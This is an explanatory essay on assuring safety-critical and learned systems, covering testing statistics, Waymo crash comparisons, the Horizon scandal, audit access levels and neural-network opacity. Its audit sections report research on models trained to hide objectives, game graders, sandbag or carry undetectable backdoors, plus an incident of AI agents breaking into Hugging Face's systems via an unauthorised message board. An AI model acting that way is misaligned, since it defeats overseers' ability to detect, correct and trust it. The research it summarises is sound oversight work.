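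Two decades later the same two authors, writing with Rushby, were more hopeful because they were considering confidence that the software has no relevant faults at all. They offered this as the first scientific explanation of why software certification in aviation works, but treated it as a hypothesis. As one experiment, they proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a particular type of flaw. The 95% figure is an expert judgement that fits the record of airliners, but nobody has measured it directly.

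A prior of this kind is hard to obtain for learned systems because it depends on people understanding the design. The 2022 work on correlated tests states that self-driving software "cannot be expected to be fault-free". CBI can instead start from a weaker belief, such as that the failure rate is probably below some target. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that relatively high prior confidence in such a belief could reduce the required road testing to a feasible amount. The assessor still has to justify the belief with something other than the road tests.

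### Bootstrapping from early operation

Even a tenfold reduction leaves 100 million hours of testing for a billion-hour claim. But a system's makers don't need confidence for all billion hours when it enters service. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new aircraft type has few copies in service, so its makers might need confidence for only 10⁵ hours in the first year. With strong prior assurance, 10⁴ hours of testing can support that. If the year passes without a failure, the hours flown become evidence for the next year and a larger fleet, and the process repeats. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

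Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. As the table shows, going from *n* hours to 10*n* without a prior means accepting a 91% chance of a failure on the way, so the operator is in effect using the public to find out whether the system is safe. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, which is the form Bloomfield and Rushby defend.

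He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that experience then lowers the estimate further. That seems right, but it makes the size of the prior very important. A worst-case chance of 3.6% is a lot if the failure is a crash. The figure falls to about 0.7% with 99% prior confidence, which Rushby and colleagues suggest as a possible threshold. If the assessors were overconfident, the first passengers face a higher risk than estimated before experience can reveal the error.

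Bootstrapping also needs a plan for responding to failures in service. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety considerably, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

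*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to deploy self-driving cars in stages. The size of each deployment depends on a conservative prediction of failure-free driving over a limited future period. Developers can limit the risk while they have little evidence and expand deployment as they gather more.

### The road case

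*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, contains the best-known application of the 3/*p* rule to cars. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 3/*p*, or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

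The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly all of RAND's figure. Its published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and counts crashes whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
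| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These numbers are more than enough to show that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It had about 180, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. Serious crashes are much rarer, but the small count matters little because the gap is so wide. The benchmark predicts 58, and Waymo had about three. Even allowing for luck, the highest true rate compatible with three crashes at 95% confidence would produce only about nine.

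The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with its own method. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The analysts were independent, but their data were only partly independent because Waymo filed the crash reports and volunteered the mileage. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate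 their crash rates.

### Why the miles do not yet settle deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles do not mean it is about to prove its cars no deadlier than human drivers, even though RAND's figure is 275 million. That figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, and Waymo itself advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place. The company acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It does not report deaths separately but includes them in the "serious injury or death" row, where the more numerous injuries could obscure them.

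Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a low death rate more plausible, but they cover only crashes that human drivers got into, and a driverless car may cause fatal crashes of other kinds.

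The target may also be far stricter than matching human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 road deaths a year in Germany would still be "a disaster" if driverless cars caused them, even though the current toll is 3,200. By the 3/*p* rule, showing a death rate one-tenth that of US drivers takes about 2.75 billion miles without a death, roughly ten times what Waymo has driven. Showing a rate one-hundredth that of US drivers takes about 27.5 billion miles.

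### Are the comparisons fair?

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars, and people often object to this. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be worked out because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

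Another worry is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt, which must lower the injury count somewhat. Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But airbags in Waymo's cars fire whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82% as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats are not the main reason for the drop in injury crashes.

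The comparison still has gaps. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it has no data to adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and its cities get hardly any snow. Many injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo adds a correction of about 32% to the any-injury benchmark, but it cannot put a confidence interval on that correction. It doesn't correct the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. These gaps don't look large enough to overturn an 82% reduction, but Waymo (2026) goes too far in calling the data "unequivocal", since Waymo acknowledges on its methodology page that no perfect comparison exists.

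Software changes are a harder problem, because Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles on a succession of releases, and the current release drove only some of them. Waymo pools the releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but it proves much less about whether next month's release is safe, since an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

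Statisticians have begun to work out how much old evidence carries over after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations (9% of scenarios, down from 14%), and an assessor who starts out 80% confident in it. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, and further old evidence adds very little. Some similar methods for software updates assume that the update is an improvement. Mileage under the old version cannot justify that assumption, so Waymo needs other evidence. It evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria before putting it on the road without a driver.

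## "Black box" as lack of access

People call a system a black box when its owner won't let them look inside, and also when they have looked and can't follow what they see. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces the opacity of algorithms to three causes, which call for different remedies:

- Secrecy: a company hides its code from competitors, or a government hides its methods from people who might evade them. A contract, a court order or a statute can end this.
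- Lack of expertise: most people can't read code. An assessor can hire someone who can.
- Inherent difficulty: a model that learned from huge amounts of data may work in ways that don't match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access struggles to follow it. No court order will help with that.

In the strict sense, a system is a black box only if its workings are kept secret, so the same model is a black box to outsiders but not to its developer. The developer may have excellent grounds for confidence that outsiders can't inspect. Outsiders can still test the system, which may be enough to support a modest claim about its failure rate, but a stricter claim would require studying the design, which they can't do.

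### Horizon: readable software, undisclosed faults

The UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Engineers at ICL, a company owned by Fujitsu, wrote the system. It involved no machine learning, and engineers could read its code. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, often relying on Horizon's figures. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't, and most of that evidence was in the hands of Fujitsu and the Post Office.

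Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults in Horizon and how to work around them, but defendants did not get to see it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, sought more information about the system's problems before her trial in 2010, but she did not get what she needed and went to prison.

The log came out only after about 550 subpostmasters sued. Experts for both sides studied it along with other support records and agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose.

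The subpostmasters used Horizon every working day, so they had far more chances to test it than most auditors get. But a shortfall on the screen looked the same whether a bug, a typing mistake or a theft had caused it. They needed the record of what had gone wrong at other branches, which is evidence from operating experience. The source code alone might have helped them much less.

### What each level of access adds

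Developers can give an assessor more or less access to an AI system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. The table follows that list, with a column for the evidence gained. Weights are the numbers a neural network learned in training, and activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input.

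| Access | What the assessor can do | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Run test sets, try attacks by hand, search automatically for inputs that cause failures | Testing |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer, and use that to guide attacks | More efficient testing |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a few examples) | Check whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back | Tests of what the model could do if someone modified it |
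| Weights and activations | Calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, attack its internal states directly, trace how it reaches an answer | Analysis of the design, and stronger tests |
| Training data and development records | Look for bias or contamination in the data, read the developer's own test results, see what it did about them | Records of how the system was built, and better-aimed tests |

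The last row is separate from the others because an assessor may have all the weights and none of the records, or the reverse. Developers can also offer fine-tuning through an online interface without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

Most such lists rank querying lowest, but no higher form of access can replace it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because querying yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Documents may describe the system the developer meant to build instead. Querying also works the same way whatever is inside the system.

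Casper and colleagues' central objection is that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. That is true, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Well-sampled tests can support the claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. But if the claim is that no wording will elicit such advice, nearly all wordings remain untried however many tests the chatbot passes. With access to the weights, an assessor can at least search for the worst wording much more efficiently.

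Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as an example of what access to activations might add. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to suit the user's politics. Querying can only produce more conversations in which it didn't. An auditor with the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the chatbot has no information about the user's politics with which to adapt its answers. That would be much stronger evidence, but it is hard to obtain, because a classifier may fail only because it is a poor one. If a classifier succeeds, the auditor has learned little, because a model's activations can contain information about the user's politics even if the model doesn't adapt its answers to suit them.

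In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the safety engineer John McDermid said he would learn nothing from looking at two billion weights. He would rather ask whether the training data match the setting in which people will use the system. At the same hearing, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that being able to query a model may not be enough for research on problems such as bias. The two views are compatible, since both call for access that fits the question. The last row of the table shows the access that is useful for McDermid's question.

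### Experiments that compare access

Researchers have tested the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where the graders were wrong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

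That result is often cited in favour of deeper access, but the experiment included only one query-only team. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and they searched the data as well as using tools to read the model's internals. The experiment therefore can't show how they would have done with the weights alone.

A much larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

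| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a method that alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

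The three best tools needed no access to internals. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone. The "honesty" method was particularly harmful because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

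The best tools still required more access than a public chat window provides. An auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or remove the usual chat format, and a developer can refuse to allow either. Much of the gain also came from the helper model, which tried many inputs at once. When the agent used the same three techniques without a helper, its success rate was no better than with chat. A better agent might therefore also get more out of the internal tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and that their main results come from a single base model. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

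Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis program together. They did this for three kinds of audit:

- Fairness: estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups.
- Manipulation: tell whether the developer passed on the model's real answer to a query, or its answer to a different one.
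- Lying: tell whether a language model's reply is a lie. Here the models knew the right answer, and some had instructions to deceive.

The first two audits used well over a thousand small models each, and the third used four large open models. For manipulation and lying, the score is the chance that the auditor's program rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

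| Audit | Gain from access to internals | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Error in the estimated gap falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor's program is large enough |
| Manipulation | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | None if the auditor sees only the model's yes-or-no predictions |
| Lying | With 100 examples and one internal layer, the score is 0.92 | With 3,000 examples and no internal layers, the score is 0.90 |

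A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. A dishonest developer can substitute a plausible answer, and the auditor then needs some trace of how the model produced it. The lying audit falls between these cases. An auditor without access to the model's internals can nearly make up for it with thirty times as many examples, but having both the internals and the extra examples is better still, with a score of 0.98 for one internal layer and 3,000 examples.

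Those lie detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of lie. On other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access to activations and the most training examples. For some kinds, more access to the model made the detector worse, perhaps because it overfit to its training examples.

Fine-tuning may be more useful than its place in the middle of the list suggests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. Neither questioning the models nor reading their activations worked reliably. Training a model on one correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had no hidden abilities, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

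### What the rules give an outside assessor

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders' access to AI systems is often limited to querying and remains at the developer's discretion. They also point to exceptions, such as tests that US and British government institutes ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.

The EU goes furthest on paper. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but does not say what any of these involves. They propose to fill the gap with three levels:

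- Querying and minimal information, for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- Limited access to internals and substantial information, for a large jump in capability.
- Full access and comprehensive information, for the biggest advances or where the decision to release depends on the result.

The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who has the weights for five days may learn less than one who has query access for two months.

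The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers under Article 92. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. These powers apply in particular circumstances and give other assessors no right of access.

US law gives outsiders less access. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that both SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets duties for the riskiest general-purpose models, assume deeper access than independent verifiers can get. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these mostly compare outcomes between groups,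 the task for which Goyal and colleagues found internals least useful. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require audits of the leading AI companies.

An incident in 2026 showed how little access to information outsiders can count on. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days, coordinating through an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation and list its limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.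 SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to cover it.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have some good reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator who studies the safety filters learns how to get past them, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without filters. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be overstretched.

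Casper and colleagues report that Google, when lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, told the EU there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Based on the experiments, the claim is about right for fairness gaps but wrong for detecting a developer who swaps the answers.

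Most of the security objections concern how an assessor gets access, and other industries have dealt with similar ones. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors analyze the weights without being able to copy them. Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. Contracts can bind them to secrecy, as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Some of these safeguards are not ready to use. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains a research problem, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some of the privacy tools must become more efficient before they work reliably at scale.

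By September 2026, the leading companies had accepted part of this. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their offices. It also reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement.

The dispute then moved from what evaluators may see to what they may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said much the same. But both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Proposals under discussion included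 having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that what a company considers crucial secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

A system can be assured even if its design is kept secret from the public. A maker of infusion pumps can show its design to the FDA without showing its competitors, and patients can rely on the FDA's findings because the maker neither chose the FDA nor edits those findings. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. If they can also cut material from the evaluators' reports, readers will have to trust the company about whatever is missing, no matter how much access the evaluators had.

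## Opacity: internals that people cannot follow

An assessor can have every weight of a neural network and still be unable to explain its answers. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two degrees of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it given enough time, but it has too many parts to review or its maker retrains it before anyone can finish. It is opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it, for example because nobody knows what its layers represent. Wood and Rebera think nearly all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Either kind of opacity interferes with checks that engineers routinely make on ordinary software. The problem is easiest to see in a system small enough to print.

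### A rule and a network for the same alarm

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump needs software to decide when to sound the low-battery alarm. An engineer could write ten lines (the figures are invented):

```
 1  charge = battery reading, in mAh
 2  load = average current over the last minute, in mA
 3  if either reading is missing or impossible:
 4      sound the alarm and stop here
 5  if the battery is more than two years old:
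 6      charge = 0.8 × charge
 7  minutes_left = 60 × charge / load
 8  if minutes_left is 12 or less:
 9      sound the alarm
10  otherwise, stay silent
```

A reviewer can challenge every line. If the reviewer asks where 0.8 comes from, someone can produce the discharge tests on old batteries, and the reviewer may object that a four-year-old battery holds much less.

Suppose the maker instead trains a small neural network on records of batteries running down. The network feeds the charge, the load and the battery's age to eight units, and sounds the alarm if a weighted sum of their outputs is above zero. It has 41 numbers in all. After training, one unit might compute 0.71 × charge − 1.32 × load − 0.05 × age + 0.18, and output the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. The reviewer can check the arithmetic but has nothing to check 1.32 against. Training stopped at that value because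 the network's alarms came at about the right time in the records. A second run from a different random start would give 41 other numbers and much the same alarms.

Opacity also makes software harder to trace. Under DO-178C, the standard guidance for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement through the detailed design to the code, and back. In the rule, the requirement to allow for worn batteries traces to lines 5 and 6. In the network, all 41 numbers may affect the alarm for worn batteries, and the same numbers affect it for new ones. If tests show that the alarm comes late for worn batteries, the engineer can change 0.8 to 0.7 in the rule and be sure that new batteries are unaffected. Retraining the network could change its answer to any input, so earlier test results are only weak evidence of how the retrained network will behave.

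*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) similarly explains the break by noting that the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights, so there is no detailed design to trace through. It also attributes the break to a loss of determinism, but this is wrong because a network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input every time, as the 41-number alarm would. The trace is missing because nobody derived the weights from the requirements.

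### Coverage, and parts nobody asked for

Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, and a tool then reports which parts of the code ran. If they tested the ten-line rule only with new batteries, line 6 would show up as never executed. Either a test is missing, or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. (Some code is meant to be inactive in a given product, and the engineers then have to show that it stays inactive.)

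A single test executes every multiplication in the network, so ordinary coverage immediately reaches 100% and is uninformative. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, instead introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test switches on. Two well-chosen tests might be enough to switch all eight of the alarm's units on and then off. But the alarm's behaviour depends on which units are on together. Eight units with three inputs can produce up to 93 on-off patterns, each with its own formula, and two tests reach only two of them. A network with a few hundred units can have more patterns than anyone could test.

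Raising neuron coverage may even make tests worse. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that tests generated to raise it exposed fewer defects and had less natural-looking inputs. The main difficulty, which a better way of counting would not fix, is that no neuron corresponds to a requirement. An idle neuron therefore doesn't suggest, as an idle line of code does, that somebody forgot a requirement or added something nobody asked for.

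Engineers look for unintended functions by measuring coverage and by reading the code. If somebody had added a line to the rule to silence the alarm at night, a reviewer would see it. With a network, the search can fail completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns sabotage, and accidental faults are presumably easier to find. But it does rule out any general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal every unintended function.

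### Checking every answer instead

The 41-number alarm can still be assured. It has three inputs, and if each takes 100 values, there are a million combinations. A computer can run them all in moments and compare each answer with the rule's. The engineer still cannot interpret the weights, but knows what the network does at every point checked.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center did this for ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers of ACAS X computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs about 4 GiB of memory, and a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table but gets some entries wrong. The researchers therefore ran their networks on every entry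 and stored the correct answers for the entries they got wrong in a small table, which the system consults before the network.

They used simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X:

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and corrections together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every entry, however bad the network is, but making up for an opaque network's errors takes memory. A worse network only needs a longer list of corrections, and in the vertical system the roughly 800,000 corrections already take up 99.4% of the space.

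The guarantee holds only at the points of a grid, but real aircraft also fly between them. (An earlier study checked continuous regions, but only for one moment in the encounter and with both aircraft at constant speeds.) The simplified horizontal system also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for the drone version of ACAS X would take about 1.2 billion states.

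The method needs a small set of possible inputs and a table of right answers, and most learned systems have neither. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ forms, and a camera on a car produces far larger images in colour. Engineers usually turn to machine learning because they can't write a table of right answers.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that where exhaustive checking is impossible, engineers should rely on simpler, conventional components that check the learned component as it runs, rather than on the learned component itself. Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, so an assessor needs prior confidence that the system has few or no faults. For critical systems, that confidence comes from understanding the design. Developers of learned components instead find the weights by experiment on a finite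 set of examples and hope the component will do as well on similar inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method that guarantees it will.

The argument is strong only for strict claims. For a target of 10⁻³, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough, and nobody has to understand the network. The collision-avoidance tables also show that prior confidence can come from something other than understanding. But for a learned component with open-ended inputs and a target of 10⁻⁹, it is hard to see where else that confidence would come from.

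The guard's contribution can be calculated. Littlewood and Rushby worked this out for pairs of components in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Let *p* be the chance that the network gives a dangerous output on a given use, and *q* the probability that the guard has any relevant fault at all. A faultless guard stops every dangerous output. If a faulty one is assumed, pessimistically, to stop none, then

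P(a dangerous output gets through) ≤ *p* × *q*.

Suppose about 30,000 tests have established that *p* is below 10⁻⁴, and the assessor is 99% confident, from analysis, that the guard is faultless. The bound is then 10⁻⁶, which would otherwise take 3 million tests. To reach 10⁻⁹ per use with the same network, the assessor would need to be 99.999% confident in the guard, and few could justify that for anything but a very simple device. So even with a guard, the network must be fairly good.

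Some guards are simple. An AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, and conventional navigation equipment can take over when it detects that the drone is about to leave. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on a closed track does not need to recognise pedestrians.

This approach is less reliable when the guard depends on perception. A guard on a self-driving car can use ordinary physics to check whether a manoeuvre is safe, but it needs the locations of pedestrians, and the software that finds them is usually a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle. Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's software kept changing its classification of her among vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown,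 and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on those classifications would have been checking the car's plans against incorrect information about the road.

An emergency brake with its own simple sensor avoids this problem but misses many hazards. The American Automobile Association found that existing automatic brakes helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A second, differently trained network might help more. If each network fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. But nobody can feasibly verify that the failures are independent, and scenes that cause one network to fail may well cause the other to fail too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will have to use machine learning but don't claim strong assurance for the result.

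### What European aviation rules accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to adapt its approval process to learned components. Its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which anticipates future rules, accepts that the existing methods need significant changes wherever a system learns. (The levels refer to how much the system does without people. At level 1 it assists them, and at level 2 it can act under their oversight.)

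The replacement is "learning assurance". The developer must take planned, systematic steps to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on unseen data and under disturbances. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main tool as a detailed statement of the conditions the component must handle. Developers use this statement to decide what data to collect and whether the data are representative. They must also trace the parameters in the statement to the operating conditions of the whole system. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to the data and the training process, which is a real improvement, but still cannot trace it to the weights.

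EASA calls opacity the "AI black box" and aims to open it "as much as practicable". Some of the evidence it wants instead is hard to produce. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), applicants must show that there are no safety gaps in the declared conditions, and one suggested method is to divide those conditions into small boxes and examine each one. With ten divisions per parameter, seven parameters give 10 million boxes and twenty give 10²⁰.

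Where the stakes are highest, the 2024 paper excludes learned components. Aviation assigns software an assurance level according to the worst effect of its failure. The rates below are the usual European limits for large aircraft and apply to the effect on the aircraft. The software itself has no numerical target.

| Assurance level | Worst effect | Permitted rate of that effect, per flight hour | Learned components in the 2024 paper |
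|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Excluded |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Excluded |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | Only those trained on labelled examples |
| D | Minor | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | Accepted |

EASA says it set the limit because there is little operating experience with its guidance and because it does not yet have an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It says it will revisit the limit as experience grows. The limit also matches what others have achieved. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted learned systems, such as one that classifies runway signs, into conventional assurance up to level C.

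The limit depends on the component's level and the fact that it learned, regardless of the evidence, so it could exclude a network even if engineers have checked every answer against a table. The paper also forbids lowering the assurance level of an item inside the bundle that contains the model and its supporting software. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a simple guard so that the network needs less assurance, but under this rule a developer apparently can't claim that reduction for a guard inside the bundle.

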